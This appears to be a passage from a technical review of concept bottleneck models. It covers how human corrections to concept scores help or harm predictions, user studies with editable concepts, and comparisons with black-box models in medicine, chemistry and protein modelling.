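Many models respond badly to corrections because their label predictors never received corrected scores during training. Concept embedding models address this with random corrections during training. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term also addresses it, by correcting all the concepts at once, and lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by only about 10%.

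But people rarely correct every concept score, and correcting only some of them can make the prediction worse than correcting none. Suppose the knee in the example has a bone spur but no joint narrowing, so the model has both wrong. The uncorrected probability of severe arthritis was 66%. Correcting both scores lowers it to 39%, but correcting only the spur raises it to 90%, because the two mistakes had partly cancelled out. This can happen even in a strict bottleneck model without leakage.

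Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting concept scores makes predictions worse in models that have unnamed neurons beside the named concepts. They made 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if, at any point, the average loss on the test images was higher than before any correction.

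Training with all concepts corrected solved the problem at the end of the path, where the loss was now lower than at the start. Along the way, however, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a term that compares neighbouring stages. If ℓ_S is the loss with the concepts in S corrected, the term is

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

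It is positive when correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse, and zero otherwise. With both terms, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%. These increases are small, but they are averages over many birds, and the loss may rise much more for individual predictions.

Corrections did harm more often when the attribute list left out more of the information needed to identify the species. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor then learns to combine the concept scores, including their usual errors, with the unnamed neurons, so correcting a score without changing the neurons produces a combination that never occurred in training. They also prove that both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage can hold almost exactly in a model where corrections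 do arbitrarily large harm. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the proof, had already cautioned that the conditions alone could not guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, because its response also depends on the label predictor.

### Experts who make mistakes

A radiologist who misses a bone spur may change a correct score to a wrong one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates such errors by randomly flipping some of the user's answers. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 when one answer in five is wrong.

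| Model | No corrections | Model trusts every answer | Model allows for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores, no links between concepts | 68.8% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| Stochastic | 70.9% | 67.1% | 76.9% |
| Latent class | 71.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

All three models did worse with this user than with no user when they treated every answer as correct. To allow for errors, the first two models received 0.8 instead of 1 for "present" and 0.2 instead of 0 for "absent". The latent class model weighs each answer against the others, so an answer that fits none of the likely profiles has little influence. On the birds, this weighting raised the model's average accuracy from 82.3% to 93.7%, while using 0.8 and 0.2 lowered the hard-score model's average accuracy from 83.0% to 75.5%.

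Both adjustments require knowing the error rate, and the simulated errors don't depend on the image. Real specialists probably make more mistakes on difficult images, where the model is also likely to need help.

More corrections can also make predictions less accurate if the source of the corrections makes mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* reports a test on a synthetic task about robots, in which a bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. After at most one correction per robot, accuracy was 91.8% with a perfect source, 88.6% with an imperfect "expert" and 83.9% with a language model. When the same sources answered for every uncertain concept, accuracy was 92.0%, 86.0% and 83.6%. The expert's additional answers removed almost two-thirds of the gain from its first.

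Another remedy is to have the model learn when to defer to a human expert. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda et al., 2025) gives the predictor of each concept, and that of the task label, one more possible output, which passes the question to the expert. Ideally, training would minimise a total penalty. Each wrong answer by the model adds 1, and each question to the expert adds a fixed amount λ, plus 1 if the expert gets it wrong.

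Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bone spur, the expert has a 20% chance, and λ is 0.05. The expected loss is 0.25 if the model asks and 0.30 if it doesn't, so it should ask. If the expert were wrong 40% of the time, asking would raise the expected loss to 0.45, and the model should rely on its own estimate. Backpropagation cannot minimise this count-based loss directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother one. They prove that it leads to the same best solution, provided the concept predictors and the label predictor share no weights and train independently.

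The experiments used artificial data and simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. With a perfect expert and a λ below 0.05, the model left every task label to the expert, which is the only reason its accuracy was 100%. The accuracy of such a system therefore means little without the share of questions it answers itself. Training also requires records of the expert's answers, so a model that has learned one radiologist's weak spots may refer the wrong questions to another.

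### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections should be especially useful when an image is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random specks to test photographs and then correcting the concepts.

Strict bottleneck models recovered completely once a user had corrected all the concepts. A correction sets the score to the same constant for every image, so the label predictor then receives the same list for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. Concept embedding models did not recover, because the network computes both the "present" and "absent" vectors from the noisy photograph. A correction only selects one of them, so the distortion still reaches the label predictor. Side channels cause the same problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it leakage poisoning,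 because the extra information that makes these models accurate on familiar images makes them less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

They propose a minimum standard: after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. Their own design, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a global part, which is the same for every image, and a residual r computed from the image. For the "present" vector of concept i,

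$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x),$$

where H is the uncertainty of the concept score in bits. If the score is 0.99, 92% of the residual remains. At 0.9, 53% remains, and at 0.5, none. Noisy images tend to produce uncertain scores, so the model relies more on the global part when the residual is least trustworthy.

On clean animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM was 88.7% accurate, compared with 90.1% for concept embeddings and 76.3% for a strict bottleneck. On noisy versions of the same photographs, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of concept embeddings. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but not on CIFAR-10, where the concept labels come from CLIP and are unreliable.

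Without corrections, noise still greatly reduced accuracy. With a quarter of the usual bird concepts and specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for concept embeddings and 74.5% for MixCEM on clean photographs. Corrections cannot help when the image is too poor for the expert to recognise the concept.

### Correcting an ordinary black box

Koh and colleagues argued that even a perfect probe would not show how to edit a black box's activations to change a single concept. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to make such an edit. It needs concept labels only for a small validation set, and it works in three steps:

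1. A probe learns to predict the concepts from the activations z of one inner layer.
2. When a user supplies concept values c′, the program searches for new activations z′ from which the probe would read those values and which stay close to the old ones.
3. The remaining layers compute a new prediction from z′.

The search minimises

$$\lambda\, L_C\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) + d(z, z'),$$

where q is the probe, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets how strictly the edit must match the user's values. Take a toy network with activations (3, 1) and a probe that halves the first activation, so the concept score is 1.5. To raise the score to 2, the smallest edit changes the activations to (4, 1) and leaves the second neuron alone. In one of the illustrations by Laguna and colleagues, edits to concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" change a prediction from otter to grizzly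 bear, which is correct.

The later layers may not respond to the edit as the user intends, because they were never trained on edited activations. Laguna and colleagues therefore measure how much corrections help. Their measure, intervenability, is the average loss before a correction minus the average loss after it. For example, if corrections reduce a root-mean-square error from 0.4 to 0.3, the intervenability in squared error is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. They then fine-tune the network to minimize the loss after corrections. The main version of the method adjusts only the layers after the edit, so the probe's input activations stay the same.

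On chest x-rays, with concepts taken from radiologists' reports, the fine-tuned black boxes responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. The method also worked when a vision-language model supplied the concept labels. However, its success depends on what the probe detects. If the probe detects fluid in the lungs through something that often accompanies it, such as a visible tube, the smallest edit may add the tube instead of the fluid. The probe's readings also do not explain the original prediction, even in a network that responds well to corrections, because that prediction never passed through the concepts.

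## Experiments with people who use concept-based models

Supporters of concept-based models expect people to make better decisions with these models than they would alone or with a black box that gives only its answer. Simulated corrections can't test this because they don't reproduce how people overlook concepts or ignore the display. A person using a model should also be more accurate than the model alone, since otherwise the person doesn't improve accuracy.

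### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which 705 participants each classified 10 items. Of these, 363 did a familiar task, judging whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, with concepts that are partly a matter of opinion. The other 342 did an unfamiliar task, sorting photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah, with concepts that people can check by looking.

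Each model used six concepts, three for each answer. For emails, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate message. The bird concepts were visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat. Because CUB's concept labels describe species, Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

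The experiment compared four groups. The first had no support, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw six boxes, coloured blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others. The fourth could click a box to switch that concept on or off and see whether the label changed. Everyone who had a model received eight items that it classified correctly and two that it got wrong. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

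| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly | Birds, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, all three kinds of support made people significantly more accurate than no support. On birds, only the two concept groups were significantly more accurate than the unaided group. Over all participants, neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group on either task, so the experiment doesn't show that concepts help more than a label alone. The concept groups were two points ahead of the label-only group on emails and three to four points ahead on birds, and the experiment may have been too small to detect gains of that size.

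The model alone was right on 80% of the items, and people with editable concepts were about three percentage points more accurate.

The instructions also differed between groups. All participants in the bird task saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups read definitions of the six features and learned which species each feature indicated. Some of their advantage over unaided people may come from these extra instructions rather than from the model. A group given the extra instructions but no model would have separated the two effects.

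Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the bird task, 130 were in the unaided group, more than half of that group. To fill the groups, Bogani and colleagues assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random. The unaided people who passed the checks were probably more attentive than average, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

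### Who edited, and whether it helped

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds). The others mostly edited where they should. On birds, participants changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed with the recorded labels and 5% of those that agreed. On emails, where the concepts are fuzzier, the figures were 22% and 9%.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, the editable group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%. Its advantage over the label-only group's 79% then became statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.049, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The same exclusion on emails produced no significant advantage over the label-only group.

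People who choose to click on boxes may be more careful than people who don't, and the label-only group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails.

Their tables weaken this reply. The tables report accuracy as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On birds, the exclusion raised the editable group's odds from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people, an increase of just over a third. On emails, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, an increase of about a quarter. The people who edited emails were therefore also more accurate than their group's average, as self-selection would predict.

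Comparing answers from the same people gives better support for editing. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of those for which they didn't. The difference remained among people who edited at least once, in an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between photographs. However, the difference could also arise if people edited mainly when they could see a feature clearly and so already knew the answer. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% with edits and 83% without).

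### When the model was wrong

Concepts should be most useful when the model makes a mistake, because a user who notices a wrong concept can decide not to trust the label. On the emails the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This difference was significant (p = 0.047), but people who saw editable concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

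There was no such protection with the birds. On misclassified birds, all three supported groups tended to do worse than unaided people, though none of the differences was significant. People with editable concepts answered correctly on 60% of these birds, or 65% when those who never edited are excluded. Bogani and colleagues attribute the benefit of editing mainly to this resistance to the model's errors, but their detailed analysis finds a significant advantage over label-only support only on birds the model had classified correctly. Each person saw just two misclassified items, so the evidence about errors is weak either way.

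The models also made many mistakes about the concepts. On test photographs of the two sparrows, the bird model found only 30% of the cases labelled "crested head". Some of these errors may come from renaming the concepts. The training labels for "crested head" recorded a brown crown, but participants read that it meant a small tuft of feathers. The labels for "warm-coloured eyebrow" originally described the nape (the back of the neck). Participants who corrected such a concept were judging a different property from the one the model had learned.

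### Trust and confidence

People may trust a model less when it displays its concepts, because they can also see its mistakes. Bogani and colleagues asked everyone who had used a model to rate eight statements on a seven-point scale. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support. When the researchers excluded people who never edited, ratings differed on one statement, that the system can perform the task better than a novice. The median rating among editors was 3.5 on emails and 4 on birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only groups.

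An exploratory analysis of the bird data tested for the same effect in people's choices. When participants could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional wrong concept seemed to make them less likely to accept a correct label. Those who could edit the concepts showed no such decline, perhaps because they could fix a wrong concept and see that the label stayed the same. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own.

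On the email task, people gave the highest possible confidence rating to a quarter of their answers, and no kind of support changed their confidence significantly. On the bird task, people with editable concepts were more confident than unaided people, with median ratings of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Unaided people rated about one in ten of their bird answers as a pure guess, roughly twice the rate of people with editable concepts.

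Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept-based models help most when users find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and actually edit them. The two tasks fit this description, but they also differ in other ways, such as whether they use text or images, so the experiments can't show which condition mattered.

### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic task with a much smaller group. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had 22 concepts, each with a slider from 0 to 1, and classified seven of the ten images correctly. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps.

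The experts were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who moved a slider scored 78.6% and the five who didn't scored 78.0%. Accuracy was higher with saliency maps (81.7% compared with 75.0%), but the difference was not significant. No group worked without the model, and none saw only its label, so the experiment cannot show how much the concepts contributed.

Furby and colleagues also treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images where they didn't use the sliders, well above its 70% accuracy, but agreed with its original label only 65.6% of the time on images where they did. Furby and colleagues infer that using the sliders helped the experts avoid trusting the model too much, but the experts may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

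Real edits differed from simulated corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if someone moved a concept's score once, to a value close to 0 or 1. Only 48 of the experts' 93 edits met this definition. In the rest, people seemed to be moving a slider to see how the diagnosis would change. Only 14 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally brought the concept scores closer to the recorded labels, but mostly did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs the concepts differently from the doctors.

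Editing may work better when the user knows best whether a concept applies. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier recommender system in which people edited a profile of their own interests, which improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. People are less likely to be wrong about their own interests than a doctor is about a skin lesion.

In their other experiment, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some groups had a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and others had one that was right 81.3%. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

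| Support | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts helped significantly (p = 0.042), though the test was one-tailed, which means it looked for a difference in only one direction and could reach significance more easily. Being able to edit them added no significant further benefit. Each group had only 13 people, and Bogani and colleagues object that continuous sliders make little sense for yes-or-no concepts. Blackjack also favours concepts more than most tasks do, because the best move depends almost entirely on the properties the model displays.

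A study with more specialists gives some support for explanations in medical terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI system explained its predictions in dermatological terms than when it gave no explanations. They looked harder at images when they disagreed with the system. An earlier paper by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), reported gains in trust and confidence, whereas Bogani and colleagues found no gain in trust among lay users.

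### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of an experiment by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. Its 125 participants looked at photographs of places. Most marked which concepts from a list were present. The program used their answers to compute scores for four possible labels, and these participants then guessed which label the model had chosen. A comparison group saw 10 example images for each label instead of concepts.

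| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people found | Model's label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The percentages in the last column assume that people chose the label with the highest score. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, without improving the predictions. Even eight concepts were only slightly more useful than example images, which people could judge faster.

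Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model's label. Most wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. This limit rests mainly on preference, since people already missed more concepts with 16 than with 8, and the study did not test performance with longer lists. The usual bird model's 112 concepts are far too many for both preference and performance.

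In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), 75 people played three games of the board game Connect 4, watched an expert program play, and then played three more games alone. While watching, some of them read concept-based reasons for the program's moves, such as that a move blocked the opponent's win. They improved significantly more than people who saw a numerical rating of the moves, only the recommended move, or no explanation.

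In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, showing players the full list of reasons at every step did not help, since they had little use for constant reminders that slowing down prevents a crash. The 105 participants improved significantly only when the explanations left out non-urgent concepts and combined repeated actions into one instruction.

People played the scored games without help, so these results concern learning rather than decision support. Each group had only 15 people. The score also rewarded moves that fitted the concepts, so it partly measured whether people had followed the advice, not just whether they played better. The reasons came from a separate model that matched game positions to prepared explanations. Such an explanation can teach a good strategy even if the program chose its move for another reason.

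### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

A person who supervises a machine has to anticipate its mistakes, so an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't improve the machine's decisions. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system that displays concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" while the car drives. They published the work in *Nature* in September 2026.

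CW-Net starts from a black-box planner, the neural network that determines how the car should move, and expresses the planner's reasoning in named concepts. This makes it closer to the post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues than to a bottleneck trained from the start. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who helped lead the study, explains that the final decision step uses only the concepts, so they are part of the computation and not a description added afterwards. Tomov also reports that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

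Models with nonsense concepts can also perform well, so that small difference does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. A road test gave more direct evidence. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

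In another test, the car braked for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that a separate safety system had applied the brakes, so the caution was justified. The concepts explained only the planner, so someone who took them as an explanation of the whole car could not have explained the braking.

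*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that CW-Net's explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately in tests on a private track, and that a larger simulation with non-experts gave similar results. Ramaswamy and colleagues found almost no such benefit for photographs, but their participants had to detect the concepts themselves and often missed them. CW-Net shows drivers the concepts that the planner has detected, including ones that don't match the road. The planner in the driving tests was an early experimental version with known gaps, so there were more mistakes for the explanations to reveal than there might be with a better planner.

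## Comparisons with black boxes in medicine, chemistry, biology and earth science

A hospital that sorts patients by urgency mainly needs accurate predictions. A chemist who gets a toxicity warning may also want to check it against accepted theory, because a model can flag a harmful molecule for the wrong reason. A demographer with satellite images may be looking for a new regularity, such as a rule linking roads and buildings to population density.

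Concept-based models are easiest to build where agreed criteria define the answer, as they do for knee arthritis. Doctors also stage many cancers with the TNM system, which covers the tumour, nearby lymph nodes and metastases. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* mentions a model of kidney cancer survival whose concepts follow that system. The list of concepts is much harder to write when nobody knows which properties matter. Chemists have no checklist for predicting how well the body will absorb a new molecule, so the model's builder has to guess which concepts to include.

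### Retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) described a two-stage system two years before concept bottleneck models got their name. The system takes OCT scans as input, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The first network labels every point in the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover anatomy, signs of disease and image faults. The second network receives only the resulting tissue map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation.

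People marked the tissue classes by hand on about three slices in each of 877 scans. The researchers also gathered 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, with a referral decision for each. They tested the system on 997 other patients, whose later medical records showed which referral was right. The two-stage system and a black box that went straight from scan to referral were each wrong for 5.5% of these patients. Of eight human experts who saw only the scans, the best two were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%.

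Predicting through a tissue map did not reduce accuracy here, probably because the map holds far more information than a short list of concept scores, including the location and shape of each pocket of fluid. But the step from map to referral is still a black box. The study compared the system with experts but did not have them correct its maps, so it doesn't show whether corrections would help.

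The tissue map was most useful when the system was tested on images from the hospital's second type of scanner. These images look quite different, and the system's error rate on 116 patients rose to 46.6%. De Fauw and colleagues then retrained only the network that draws the map, adding 152 hand-marked scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). They needed no new referral decisions, because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine made the scan. A black box has no separate part for reading the scanner's images, so adapting one would normally require new scans with known referrals.

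They warn that the approach may not transfer to diseases where the map leaves out something important. Each point on the map gets a single label, which can't show the degree of something like inflammation. For another retinal condition, in which a membrane grows over the retina, *iERM* reports that a similar two-stage system graded severity better than an ordinary classifier on its own hospital's data and on two outside datasets.

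### X-rays and skin images from different patient groups

A black box can also fail on new patients because it has learned to recognise something other than the disease. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether concepts from medical literature reduce this risk.

To build the concept list, a program searched millions of PubMed articles for the names of the diseases, and GPT-4 turned the passages into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). The new concepts became the search terms for the next round, until the list had 150. For the x-rays, the concept labels came from 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. A language model marked whether each report implied the concept. Skin images had no such reports, so GPT-4V wrote captions for 56,590 of them.

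The label predictor is a single layer of weights. A language model also stated whether each concept c should count for or against each disease y, written as s = +1 or −1, and training adds a penalty for weights that disagree:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N N_C} \sum_{y,c} \big|\tanh(w_{yc}) - s_{yc}\big|.$$

N is the number of diseases, N_C is the number of concepts, and tanh maps any weight into the range from −1 to 1. If a concept should count in favour of a disease, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of −2 adds 1.96.

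Ten of the datasets were deliberately built so that a pattern in the training data was reversed in the test data. In one, for example, all the patients with a disease were of one sex and all the healthy ones of the other during training, and the sexes were swapped for testing. Others used age, race or skin colour, the patient's position, the site on the body, or the hospital. Each test had two equally common answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Another ten datasets were split randomly into training and test data. The table shows average accuracy.

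| Model | X-rays: same pattern / reversed / random split | Skin: same pattern / reversed / random split |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, fully retrained | 96.7% / 17.0% / 70.2% | 95.6% / 47.6% / 84.3% |
| Black box, only last layer trained | 95.2% / 30.7% / 73.8% | 91.9% / 52.1% / 82.8% |
| Black box also trained on the concept data | 86.9% / 55.1% / 67.0% | 88.9% / 59.1% / 77.2% |
| Concepts plus a side channel | 95.2% / 30.6% / 74.7% | 92.2% / 52.0% / 81.7% |
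| Concept bottleneck | 89.7% / 58.8% / 73.1% | 86.0% / 70.5% / 78.1% |

An accuracy of 17% is far worse than guessing, so the retrained black box had mostly learned to recognise the patient group. The bottleneck model was much more robust, with the largest differences on data that mixed hospitals. When the skin images came from two hospitals and the pattern reversed, the retrained black box was right 10.0% of the time and the bottleneck model 77.5%.

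The bottleneck itself accounts for only part of this protection. On the x-rays, a black box that had also trained on the concept data reached 55.1%, only a few points below the bottleneck model, so most of the protection there came from what the network had learned about medical findings. On the skin images, the bottleneck itself added more than 11 points. Adding a side channel removed the protection in both cases, because the network could again use the patient group.

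The bottleneck model also relied partly on age. It was right on only 38.8% of x-rays with the reversed age pattern, so its concept scores must have carried information about age. However, a complete reversal is much more extreme than the differences normally found at a new hospital.

On randomly split data, the bottleneck model roughly matched the black boxes on x-rays but was 6.2 points behind the best one on skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin images to the lack of a large set of such images with real text, which made the concept detectors less accurate. Two medical students rated a sample of 30 concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. The PubMed concepts for x-rays scored 3.70 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether a person could verify them from the image.

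*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that doctors' corrections to a model's concepts on images from unfamiliar patients often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve accuracy across datasets.

### Ovarian ultrasound

In *Beyond Explanation*, a smaller clinical comparison from October 2026, Thapa, Quest and colleagues tried a different use for concept changes. They started with black boxes that classify ovarian masses in ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic. They translated each network's activations into the embedding space of BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on about 15 million medical images with text, and built a concept layer there. The 34 concepts, which included fluid in the abdomen and solid parts in a cyst, came from clinical records, with advice from specialists.

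They trained the models on 361 samples and tested them on 164 from the same source and 644 from a different one. On the same-source samples, the black boxes were 89% accurate and the concept-based model 85%, a difference of about seven samples. On the different-source samples, the black boxes were 73% accurate and the concept-based model 74%. Neither result shows convincingly that one kind of model is more accurate than the other.

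They then used concept changes to improve the model. For each wrong prediction, a program ranks the concepts by how strongly they affect the correct label. It tries switching the top concept on or off, then every combination of the top two, and so on until the prediction becomes correct. The altered concept lists, paired with the correct labels, serve as extra training data for the label predictor. This raised accuracy on the 644 samples to 75.3%, a gain of about eight correct predictions, and left accuracy on the 164 samples unchanged.

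The search chooses a change to a concept score because it produces the right label, without anyone first checking that the score was wrong. If the model misclassifies a cyst whose concepts it has scored correctly, the search will replace one of those scores with a wrong one. A changed prediction shows only what the model responds to, which is not enough to support Thapa and colleagues' description of the method as separating causal concepts from spurious ones. They also changed concepts on held-out data without making clear whether those images were separate from the test images, and any overlap would inflate the gain. Specialists reviewed the predictions and changes, but the paper presents individual cases rather than a rate of agreement.

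The concept-based model had a clearer lead on 1,000 chest x-rays with five possible findings and 10 concepts taken from radiologists' reports. Its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 53.7% for a black box with a newly trained last layer. The extra training raised the concept-based model's accuracy to 59.0%.

### Molecules

Labeling concepts is one of the main difficulties in building concept-based models, but chemists can avoid it because software can compute many properties of a molecule from its structure. *GlassMol* (Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the free program RDKit to compute 200 properties for every molecule, including the number of certain chemical groups and estimates of surface area. Given a description of each task, such as predicting liver injury, GPT-4 then chose the 40 most relevant properties.

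An encoder reads the molecule, a small network estimates the 40 descriptors, and a single layer of weights turns those estimates into a prediction. All parts train jointly. The encoder is either a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points joined by bonds, or a small language model, which reads the molecule as a line of text. Each black-box baseline has the same design but without the concept layer or the concept loss.

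The 13 tasks concern how the body handles a drug and whether the drug is toxic. A scaffold split kept molecules with the same core structure together, so the models were tested on cores they had not trained on. This is closer to real drug discovery than a random split. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a molecule with the property gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows seven of the tasks.

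| Task | Text encoder: black box / concepts | Graph encoder: black box / concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a potassium channel in the heart (hERG) | 0.726 / 0.765 | 0.790 / 0.695 |
| Inhibits a pump that removes drugs from cells (Pgp) | 0.801 / 0.903 | 0.899 / 0.861 |
| Oral bioavailability | 0.556 / 0.679 | 0.615 / 0.572 |
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 0.792 / 0.842 | 0.855 / 0.855 |
| Injures the liver (DILI) | 0.814 / 0.851 | 0.818 / 0.850 |
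| Absorbed in the intestine (HIA) | 0.880 / 0.989 | 0.768 / 0.867 |
| Crosses into the brain (BBB) | 0.856 / 0.892 | 0.840 / 0.867 |

With the text encoder, the concept-based model beat the black box on all 13 tasks, by an average of 0.057. With the graph encoder, it was better on nine, tied on mutations, and worse on bioavailability, the drug pump and the heart channel. The bioavailability difference is within the variation between training runs, but the heart channel difference is not. Accuracy matters on the heart channel task because drugs that block this channel can cause dangerous heart rhythms. It is also the only task on which the best black box beat the best concept-based model, whichever encoder each used.

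In Rivera and colleagues' results, the average gain with the text encoder was about 0.04 on the three toxicity tasks and 0.06 on the other ten. With the graph encoder, the concept-based model did worse than the black box on toxicity on average, because of its result on the heart channel. These results don't support their claim that the gains were largest on toxicity tasks, or their suggestion that concepts help the model find the parts of a molecule that make it toxic.

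The overall gain has two possible explanations, which the experiments don't separate. Learning to estimate 40 chemical properties may improve the encoder, as learning bird attributes did for the multi-task network. The final prediction may also benefit from leakage. Giving the exact descriptor values from RDKit to the same single layer of weights would help separate the two. If that did worse than the full model, leakage would be the likely reason.

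Randomly distorting the concept labels during training hardly lowered accuracy. This makes leakage more plausible, because a model that depended closely on the true descriptors should become less accurate if its descriptor estimates got worse. The researchers instead take the result as a sign of robustness. The choice of descriptors still mattered, since randomly chosen ones did significantly worse than those chosen by GPT-4. Accuracy also rose as the list grew from 10 to 40 descriptors and then levelled off.

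The check against chemical knowledge was limited to two drugs. For each, the researchers compared the parts of the molecule that contributed most to the prediction with those highlighted by TopoPool. The two methods largely agreed, but TopoPool is also a computational model, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory result.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added 718 named concepts to such a model. Some came from annotations in protein databases, such as the organism or biological process, and others were physical properties, such as electric charge, that software computes from the sequence.

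As in the later models from Guide Labs, a single layer of weights combines the named concepts with unnamed information from a side channel, here to predict each hidden amino acid. The researchers list the side channel as a drawback but consider it unavoidable.

They measured perplexity on 10,000 test antibodies from a public dataset. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids that remain plausible under the model's predictions, so lower is better. ESM2 and LBSTER are protein language models without concepts.

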